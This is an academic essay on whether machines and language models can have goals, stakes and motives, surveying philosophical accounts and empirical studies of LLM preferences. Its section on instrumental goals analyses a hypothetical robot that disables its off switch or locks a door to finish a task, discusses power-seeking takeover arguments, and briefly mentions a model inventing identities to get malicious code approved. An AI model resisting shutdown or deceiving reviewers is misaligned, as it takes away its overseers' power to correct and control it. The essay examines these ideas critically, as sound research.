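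A simulated organism raises a similar problem. Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of self-production in 1974. In the model, a catalyst turns simulated particles into links, the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. If the chain stays broken long enough, the catalyst drifts away and the "cell" is gone. Its parts play the same roles as the parts of a simple cell, so a functionalist may see no reason to deny that it has something to lose.

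Varela and Maturana reserved the word "living" for systems that produce themselves in physical space. A critic can add that the simulated cell's existence really depends on the computer, which the cell does nothing to keep running. But a fish depends on the sea and does nothing to keep it from drying up. If the critic's point is that the simulated cell is only a pattern that something else sustains, the critic also has to explain why the same isn't true of the fish, which is harder.

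The argument also confuses what an organism needs with what it wants. A tree needs water, and its roots may grow towards it, but most people would say that the tree wants water only in the sense that Searle's lawn was thirsty. A stake isn't enough to motivate people either. The man with the brain tumours who stopped swimming knew he could lose his life, but he didn't kick. So even if Jonas was right about what makes something alive, that doesn't explain what makes it want anything. A defender can answer that a stake was meant to be necessary, not sufficient, but then the climber who can't be hurt is a counterexample unless she has some other kind of stake.

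Someone who wants to climb a mountain does have a stake in a sense, because she loses something she cares about if bad weather keeps her off it. But she has this stake only because she wants to climb, so a stake of this kind can't be what makes wanting possible.

### Is anything good or bad for a language model?

The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reached the question of stakes by asking whether language models can make assertions. In *AI assertion* (2025), they argue that asserting is a social practice with rules. A speaker who asserts things must produce statements whose function is to describe the world, and other people must be able to sanction the speaker for breaking the rules. For example, neighbours may stop trusting a man who keeps lying to them.

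Butlin and Viebahn think that a language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its statements the function of describing the world, but they argue that it still can't be sanctioned. Cappelen and Dever quote them as writing that "nothing is good or bad for" large language models. On this view, retraining a model that gives false answers doesn't punish it, any more than replacing a car's brakes punishes the car. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes seriously the idea that chatbots assert things, but finds the objections weighty.

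Their claim is about interests and does not by itself imply that language models have no goals. Butlin argued earlier that systems trained by reinforcement do have goals. He can consistently hold both views if a system can pursue an outcome without benefiting from reaching it, but defenders of the stake condition deny that this is possible.

Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction, from wanting to having something to lose. They think that ChatGPT wants to answer people's questions, and that how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals. They therefore say we should assume by default that ChatGPT's "life" goes less well if we delete it, train it on false information or ask it hopelessly confused questions, since each would frustrate what it wants.

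They consider the objection that nothing changes for a model when it fails. They point out that ChatGPT can recognise a failure and apologise, and they think the objection asks for too much. If a woman spends her life building a school and it burns down the week after she dies, many people would say that her life went less well than it might have, although she never found out.

Another objection is that the system's goals belong to its trainers, so only the trainers gain or lose. Cappelen and Dever answer that ChatGPT can choose whether to win or lose from a given chess position and then play accordingly. It chooses because somebody asked it to, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that people have a further interest behind each of their interests either.

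They also discuss the worry that billions of copies of a model could outweigh human beings in our moral decisions. They reply that things might go better or worse for a language model, but never by much. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but they don't explain what would keep the difference so small.

In 2025 Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models. Daily Nous (2025) reported that Eleos AI, which Butlin runs with the philosopher Robert Long, did part of the work, and that the assessment found consistent preferences in Claude's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever could treat such preferences as evidence that the model has something to gain. Someone who accepts the stake condition would say the preferences show only what the model tends to choose.

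Cappelen and Dever's answer works better against the stake condition than against Butlin and Viebahn. It describes how wanting could create a stake, as it does for the climber, so a critic can't assume that the stake has to come first. But a missile has a goal too, and hardly anyone thinks it is bad for the missile to follow a flare instead of its target. To exclude missiles, Cappelen and Dever need to say that only the frustration of real desires is bad for a system. They think ChatGPT has desires, but someone who doubts this will have no reason to accept that failure is bad for it.

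## Can a system have goals without drives?

A company has no drives such as hunger, but economists explain its prices by saying that it aims at profit. If they are right, something can have a goal without a drive. Whether a machine can too depends partly on what counts as having a goal. Some philosophers say that a system has whatever goals best explain its behaviour, while others say that it needs a particular kind of internal state. Some computer scientists ask instead how the system would behave if its actions had different effects.

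### Goals as the best explanation

Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves by tracing the electricity through its circuits or by following the instructions in its program. She could also assume that the computer will choose the best move, given the rules and aims of chess. Dennett pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the circuits or the instructions, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the computer as a rational player.

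Dennett did not claim at the time that the computer really had desires. He thought someone who preferred to call them "Intentional whatnots" would make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Philosophers call the stronger view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be accurate, cover many different circumstances and be easy to apply. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because we have no separate way of knowing when an apple will want this. If a man wants coffee, we can predict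 that he will buy a cup, lose interest after several cups, and probably want another tomorrow. This explanation works even if the man isn't conscious of the desire.

By these standards, a thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett said that it turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough, and he talked about clams and apple trees in the same way. But "the switch opens at 20 degrees" is just as easy to apply and explains everything the thermostat does. Assuming that a chess program wants to win is more useful, because it helps predict moves in positions that nobody has seen before. But it predicts nothing outside the game, whereas a woman's desires help explain what she does at work, in the kitchen and in an argument with her brother.

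Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, set a much higher standard. He held that only a creature able to interpret someone else's speech could have beliefs, which rules out dogs as well as the chess program.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other in his book *Inquiry* (1984), which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

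Since each half of the definition uses the other, a single action can fit many pairs of desires and beliefs. A woman who walks to the fridge may want milk and think there is milk inside, or want beer and think there is beer. If we tell her that the milk has run out and she keeps walking, she probably wasn't after milk. Observing more behaviour rules out more pairs, but may never narrow them down to one.

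Dennett accepted the circle and looked for a starting point outside it. For an unfamiliar creature, he would start from what it needs to survive, and for a person, from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. An interpreter therefore does rely on needs when the subject is alive. For the chess computer, Dennett could use the aims of the game instead. An interpreter who has neither will find it hard to identify a goal. If we found an unknown machine moving stones across a field, we might have to watch it for a long time to learn whether it was building a wall or clearing the ground. But the machine could have a goal even if we had trouble discovering it.

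### Goals as states inside the system

Two chess programs could make the same move in every position even if one searches ahead for checkmate and the other looks up each position in an enormous table. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to say that both want to win. Representationalists can disagree, because they hold that a system wants an outcome only if it has an internal state that stands for that outcome and helps cause its behaviour.

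Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out conditions that other philosophers have proposed for such a state. It must have effects, and it must have content that the world can match or fail to match. It must also behave roughly as common sense expects of a desire, so that the system tends to act in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if its beliefs were true. This last condition is essentially Stalnaker's definition of desire, applied to a part of the system.

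The program that searches for checkmate fits these conditions fairly well. A thermostat might too, since its dial setting stands for 20 degrees and helps determine when the boiler runs. A sceptic can say that the setting stands for 20 degrees only because the manufacturer printed numbers on the dial. Butlin thinks that DQN, the program that learned Atari games, has goals, but a representationalist may disagree because DQN doesn't represent what its moves lead to.

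Companies might also have goals without drives. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites the philosopher Christian List, who defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks that firms, courts and states can literally be agents of this kind. A sales target represents an outcome and changes what the staff do. Fourie also reports an objection from Velasquez, who argues that a company's actions always originate in its members and that we can speak of the company's own intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If Velasquez is right, companies are a poor example of goals without drives, because their goals come from people, who have drives.

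Researchers can look for representations in a neural network with a probe, a small second network trained to predict some fact from the first network's internal activity. Using probes, they have found signs that models trained to predict Othello moves represent the board, although the results depended on whether the researchers labelled the squares by colour or by player.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are enough to identify beliefs or desires. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she says and does outside the courtroom. Goals raise the same difficulty. A state in a chess program that represents checkmate could be a prediction, a warning or an aim, and we can tell which only from how the program uses it in many positions. So representationalists still have to study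 behaviour.

Friedman and Duede also discuss a longer list of signs of desire that Cappelen and Dever use. It includes taking pleasure in an outcome, paying attention to news about it, and tending to desire what one needs to survive and reproduce. A system can count as having desires if it shows enough of these signs, even if it lacks some, so a machine without needs could still qualify.

### Goals as sensitivity to consequences

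*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it has no goal of stopping the water, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

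In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The experimenter can change the ice, the position of the cheese, or both:

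| Chance that the mouse goes where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the cheese is usually on the right, but the ice usually carries the mouse opposite to where it aims. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should therefore aim left, but one that has merely formed a habit of turning right will keep turning right.

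A further experiment can distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. If the experimenter starts delivering the cheese wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, but a mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square still does.

A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making it colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the new device, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they say that a network trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once its weights are fixed, but that the system that trained it is.

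In chess, the answer depends on the program. Suppose the rules changed so that knights moved three squares and one to the side instead of two and one. A program that searches ahead from a list of rules will adapt as soon as somebody updates the list, just as a person will adapt when someone tells her about the change. A trained network that chooses moves without searching will probably keep playing as if knights moved the old way.

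It is debatable whether updating the list informs the program of a change or turns it into a different program. Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse is aware of the changes, perhaps through repeated trials, but learning also changes the mouse. If an engineer may rewrite a list of rules, someone could ask why she may not rewire the thermostat. The test needs an independent account of what counts as telling a system something, which isn't easy to give for simple machines.

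The accounts give these results for the three standard cases:

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Borderline, because a description of the switch explains as much | Has the goal of winning, within the game | Has many goals |
| Representationalism | Borderline, depending on whether the dial setting counts | Has the goal if it represents checkmate and searches for it | Has many goals |
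| Causal test | Fails alone but passes together with its designers | Passes if it can take in new rules | Passes |

A chess program that searches ahead could pass every account's test for having goals, except Davidson's, without having anything like hunger. So there is a good case that a system can have goals without drives. It is less clear whether such a system also has desires, since Carruthers, for example, would look for some degree of pleasure, which none of these tests requires.

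### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than just whether it has goals. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

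The researcher first writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A system with that goal might be good or bad at reaching it, so the researcher considers every possible level of success. For each level, she works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that her prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. She then chooses the level that best predicts what the system actually does. For a single decision with n options,

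MEG = average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)]

where P(action) is the probability that the best prediction gave to the action that the system took. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose there are two actions and one of them is right. If the system chooses the right one with probability p, the best prediction also uses p, and the formula becomes

MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

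The result is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms:

| How often the system chooses right | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time, at random | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A system that makes one mistake in ten loses almost half the score. A system that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right, because a system doesn't miss every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

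A high score requires more than predictable behaviour. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and each is equally likely. If the mouse always turns left, its movements are perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, and its score for the goal of getting the cheese is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the goal that the programmers had set, and one that acted at random half the time scored 0.20. In a second experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach and so made reaching it weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The best possible agent's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, though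 it was slightly lower, at 16.8, with three squares.

The researchers also had the computer search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The scores then stayed between 32 and 36 however wide the target was, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal. This best-fitting goal was narrower than the one set by the reward.

A system's score depends heavily on which goal researchers test. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very insightful. A low score also proves little, because the system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to test. The score can change with circumstances, so a goal may score well only because it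 happened to fit the situations in which researchers observed the system.

The measure also doesn't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect one outcome only through another, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the more distant one. Suppose a father's driving affects his daughter's education only by getting her to school. He will score at least as high for getting her to school as for having her educated, and we can't tell from the score which he cares about for its own sake.

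The measure also doesn't identify whose goal a system is pursuing. If two robots deliver parcels equally well in the same surroundings, they get the same score, even if one follows its owner's instructions and the other came to care about parcels on its own. Similarly, when a person and a robot share the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' method wrongly treats all the decisions as belonging to a single agent.

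Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the score either, so the measure can't show whether a system is badly off. It also gives zero for any outcome the system can't affect. A woman watching a football match on television can't influence the result, so she scores zero for the goal of her team winning, however badly she wants it.

### Staying switched on to fetch the coffee

Some goals arise as means to others, as the goal of getting a battery did in means-ends analysis. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that staying in operation would often be a goal of this kind. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few means, such as self-preservation, keeping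 one's present goals and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

In an invented example, a robot gains 10 units of utility if it delivers a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. It can disable its switch first, which takes 1 unit of effort.

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 = 8

disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

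The robot disables the switch, although its utility function contains nothing about survival. If the chance of being switched off were only 5%, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9.5, and the robot would leave it alone. In general, it disables the switch if the chance of losing the coffee times the value of the coffee is greater than the utility lost by disabling the switch.

The robot's tendency to stay switched on isn't a drive in the sense that hunger is. Once it has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on, and if its task were to crash into an asteroid, it would destroy itself. Omohundro did call such tendencies drives, but he meant only that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

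The argument also works only if the robot represents the switch, understands that being off would prevent the delivery, and includes disabling the switch among the plans it considers. Ordinary chess programs do none of this, because they search only through board positions, which don't include the power supply. A thermostat is even less able to protect itself. So a system can have a goal, on several of the accounts above, without any tendency to preserve itself.

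Fourie defines instrumental goals in AI as useful means that nobody has explicitly programmed. He cites as anecdotal evidence a security test in which an Anthropic model invented several identities to get malicious code approved. His definition assumes that developers program the final goal, but training may leave a network with a final goal that nobody chose. That would make it harder to predict which means would serve that goal.

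### Does intelligence bring an urge to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected fears of a machine takeover in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two occur together in humans. Natural selection gave our ancestors a survival instinct, and life in social groups rewarded those who gained power over others. Machines have not had to compete in this way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect them to develop the same urges, however intelligent they become.

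Zador and LeCun's argument about evolution is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine will start wanting power once it is clever enough. Omohundro and Bostrom could accept all of it, because their own argument needs only a goal and a sufficiently capable planner. The coffee robot, for example, has no urge for power and still disables its off switch.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online exchange with them, using a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Both men could agree about what the robot would do with a badly chosen goal. Their disagreement had shifted from instincts to how likely engineers are to choose such a goal and how easily they could correct it.

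In the invented example, an engineer could subtract 3 units for touching the switch. Disabling it would then be worth 6, and the robot would leave it alone. But the robot might also be able to keep people away by locking the kitchen door. It would lose 1 unit by doing so, but this option would still be worth 9 because the penalty for touching the switch wouldn't apply. LeCun could say that the engineer would notice and add another penalty. Russell's side could answer that a capable planner may find a way around the rules that the engineer didn't foresee. The example can't show which of them is right about real machines.

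They also mean different things by a takeover. To get from disabling a switch to ruling over people, the argument needs further premises, for example that the machine's goal has no natural stopping point, that controlling people would serve that goal, and that the machine could gain this control without too much risk or effort. Zador and LeCun attack the idea that machines would want domination for its own sake, but the more serious question about Bostrom's argument is how often these premises hold.

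Mathematical work supports part of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it best to keep one's options open. Suppose a machine that is switched off gets one outcome, while a machine that stays on can choose among four others. If we rank the five outcomes at random, the top-ranked one is among the four with probability 4/5. But the result is about the best possible policy for a reward, and Turner later argued that trained networks needn't pursue reward at all.

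The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also by supposing that someone picks an agent's desires at random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires, leave less to chance and give it more choices later. He didn't find a bias towards the other means on the list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. In the example with five outcomes, staying on is attractive because the machine can then choose among four of them. If chance decided instead, the machine would be about as likely to prefer being off as staying on.

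In 2025 Christian Tarsney argued that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining almost total power.

These results count against the claim that nearly any goal would make a machine dangerous. They don't show that the machines people build will be safe, because nobody picks a machine's goals at random. A company may want an assistant that finishes long tasks despite obstacles, and being switched off is an obstacle to finishing a task.

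Even if such a machine protected itself, it would not have the kind of stake Jonas had in mind, in which wants grow out of the need to stay alive. The coffee robot keeps itself going only because it already has a goal. A critic who thinks the goal was never the robot's own can say the same of its efforts to stay switched on.

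## Do language models have motives?

The coffee robot is imaginary, but researchers can run experiments on language models and on agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools and memory. An experimenter can ask a model how much it wants to do something, offer it choices, test whether an incentive makes it work harder, or watch what it does without a task. So far these tests have produced different results.

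### Asking a model how motivated it is

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. The models tended to give high scores to programming and low scores to repetitive work, although one might expect systems trained to be helpful to rate everything highly. The category of the task accounted for 68% of the variation in scores.

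The answers were also stable. Each model rated every task twice in separate sessions, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two ratings typically differed by about 5 points, but by about 16 for Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models.

Stable answers need not describe a motive. A model could call counting tedious every time because it has learned from human writing that people find it so. Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' scores correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. For example, people expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models reported high motivation to do so, although none of them could do physical work such as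 walking a dog. This looks more like repeating what people say about themselves than reporting a motive.

The researchers then compared the ratings with how well the models did the tasks. GPT-4o, one of the five models, judged every answer on seven qualities, including completeness and apparent effort. The correlation between reported motivation and overall performance was between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked about motivation. The ratings therefore accounted for about 11% to 17% of the variation in judged performance, which is similar to what psychologists find in people. GPT-4o was judging its own answers as well as the other models', but a different judge gave similar results on average in preliminary runs.

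A bigger problem is that the ratings may reflect ability. The tasks included 169 that required physical action and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. The researchers also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, so no model could have counted to a billion. A model that gives low scores to tasks it can't do will produce a correlation between "motivation" and performance whether or not it has any motives. The models' overall ratings did correlate with their ratings of their own mastery, but they correlated more strongly with their ratings of interest.

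The correlation was highest, at 0.41, when the researchers asked a model after the task how motivated it had been while doing it. By then the model's answer was part of the conversation, so it could have been rating that answer rather than recalling its motivation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of such reports. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have made a separate secret choice in each run. When he asked which option they had chosen, the models named one anyway, and their answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt stated their secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model can therefore report a choice that is in its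 text, but it can also report one it never made, and it could likewise report motivation it never had during a task.

The models' choices are better evidence. Nahum and colleagues showed them 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. When a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task, in a separate session, about 12 points higher than the other on average. So the ratings are not just noise, but they are only weakly related to the choices. The models picked the higher-rated task in about 58% of pairs on average, and two of them did so only about half the time, although tied ratings may have lowered these figures. The researchers also stopped each model once it had named its choice, so the test doesn't show whether it would have kept at the task.

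Some prompts also included a sentence or two before the task, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward. When choosing between two tasks, the models picked the one with the reward 81% of the time. They picked a task only 12.5% of the time if the prompt said it was probably too difficult and that effort would make no difference. When they had to do a task, discouraging prompts made their answers shorter and worse. Encouraging prompts raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the answers.

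Ability can't explain these results, because the task was the same with and without the added sentence. But the discouraging prompt ended with a statement that there was "no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions could take that as a request to do less. An employee whose boss says this may lose motivation or may simply do as he suggests, and a shorter answer would look the same in either case.

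The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them were small even then, so the results may not apply to current systems. Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they have motivation and leave open whether the motivation exists as an internal state.

### Coherent choices

Another way to look for motives is to test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and required them to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

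They then looked for a single scale that would explain the choices. On this scale, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and the probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ turns the size of the gap into a probability. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time. If they have the same average utility, it should pick each half the time.

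If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot, its choices form a cycle and no fixed scale can fit them. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle for a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the figure was below 1% for the largest models, and that larger models also tended to choose more decisively. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some values that their developers did not want, such as placing AIs above people.

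*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model ranks its options on a single scale. If choices come from one scale plus ordinary noise, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The study finds that models' preferences break this rule even when the wording and order of the options are fixed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, breaks it when choosing between outcomes in moral dilemmas. The paper proposes instead that a model uses several rankings, as someone looking for a flat might rank some by rent and others by distance from work.

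This criticism is weaker against Mazeika's formula than it first seems. The 80% rule holds if every outcome has the same amount of noise, but the formula lets the amount vary. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A and B each have a variance of 0.25 while C has a variance of 25. The model will then pick A over B 92% of the time, B over C 58% of the time, and A over C 65% of the time. This breaks the rule even though all three outcomes are on a single scale. A majority cycle, in which a model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, would be harder for Mazeika and colleagues to explain.

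Even perfectly coherent choices would not show that the model wants anything. Someone could rank the 500 outcomes alphabetically without creating a cycle. The models' rankings clearly have more to do with value than that, but a model could also rank outcomes by how good most people would think them, or by what a polite assistant ought to prefer. Choosing an outcome in the test also doesn't bring it about, and the model has no opportunity to act on its ranking.

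Developers have tested models' preferences by offering them a choice of tasks. In its 2025 assessment of its Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that Claude avoided tasks that could cause harm and favoured creative and helpful ones. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to tell whether Claude avoided these tasks out of dislike or out of a habit of refusing.

### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

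A woman who wants to visit her sister will usually act on that wish, for example by saving for the fare. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models' preferences affect their actions in this way, using seven models including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure with outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality, saving animals or adopting a policy. The resulting scales predicted 94% of the choices they had held back, so these models also had coherent preferences.

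The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt:

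| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard with no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer with "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first row would be 50% if the prize made no difference, and chance could explain a result of 51.2%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, whereas 25 showed a benefit from the plea. The models did no better work to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Bigger differences in ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

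The models resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, who squeezed as hard as they were told to but no harder when offered more money. In the toy equation F = F₀ + kV, a model's ranking gives a value for V, but k, the effect of that value on effort, seems to be close to zero. The resemblance supports the distinction between valuing an outcome and being motivated by it, but it is not evidence that the models and the patients behave this way from the same cause.

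Another explanation is that the models may not have believed a good translation would save anyone. A person who received such an offer by email would probably doubt it too. But the models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they didn't ignore prizes entirely. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and had removed outright refusals from the results. Perhaps what a model has learned to avoid affects its work more than its stated preferences do.

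After the plea, the models wrote essays that were about 17 words longer and reports on technical failures that were about 66 words longer, with more unusual words in both. The plea may have motivated the models to try harder, or it may have told them more clearly what kind of text to write. If the second explanation is right, the experiment shows that instructions affect quality, and the comparison with human motivation is looser than it seems.

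Other experiments have had mixed results. In a 2026 study that Zhou and Ackerman summarise, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long a model persists at a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives it. Persistence may be better evidence of a motive than the quality of a short essay, since motives help keep an agent working towards a goal. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and they don't rule out that some models' preferences affect their work.

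Researchers can study effort without offering a prize by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's ability on the parts of a task, calculated how well it should do on the whole task, and compared that with how well it did. For example, a model that can look up prices and add them correctly should be able to find the cheapest basket of groceries. If it looks up two prices and then guesses, it hasn't failed for lack of ability. Most models fell short of what they could have achieved, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

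This is a useful way to separate ability from motivation, which Nahum's correlations could not do. But the researchers supplied the goal, so a perfect score would show that a model wholeheartedly pursues a goal it is given, as the General Problem Solver did.

### Agents with no assigned task

To find out whether a model would come up with a goal, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, an agent could write to a memory that lasted through the run and send messages to a human operator, who gave brief replies. Szeider found three patterns in the 18 runs:

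| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Planned and carried out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Developed theories about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 chose to read about ant colonies, whose members find good routes by following scent trails. It invented an algorithm with a second kind of scent that warns ants away, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea and then looked for mistakes in it. In another run, Gemini predicted it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and treated this as an interesting result about its own predictability.

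Nobody told o3 to study ants, so choosing that subject went well beyond finding means to an assigned goal. But the agents had more direction than "left alone" suggests. According to the prompt, they had no external task and could do what they wanted, and they were also "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. An agent that explores after reading this is roughly following its instructions. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator told it much the same thing.

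The agents also could not stop, because whenever a model finished a response, software outside the model started it again with everything it had written so far. Without that loop, the model would have stopped after one response. In this experiment, several things together served as a motive. The model chose ants as the subject, the loop started each new cycle, and the text from earlier cycles helped keep the model on the subject.

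People also depend on things outside themselves to keep going. A novelist may need a deadline and a page of yesterday's notes to start writing, and we still say that she wants to write the book. Unlike the agents, she can usually find another way to start if she loses the notes, or decide to give up the book. An experimenter could make the agents' situation more like hers by removing the word "exploration" from the prompt and adding a tool that ends the run. If an agent then kept studying the ants for ten cycles when it could have stopped, that would be much better evidence that it had a motive for doing so.

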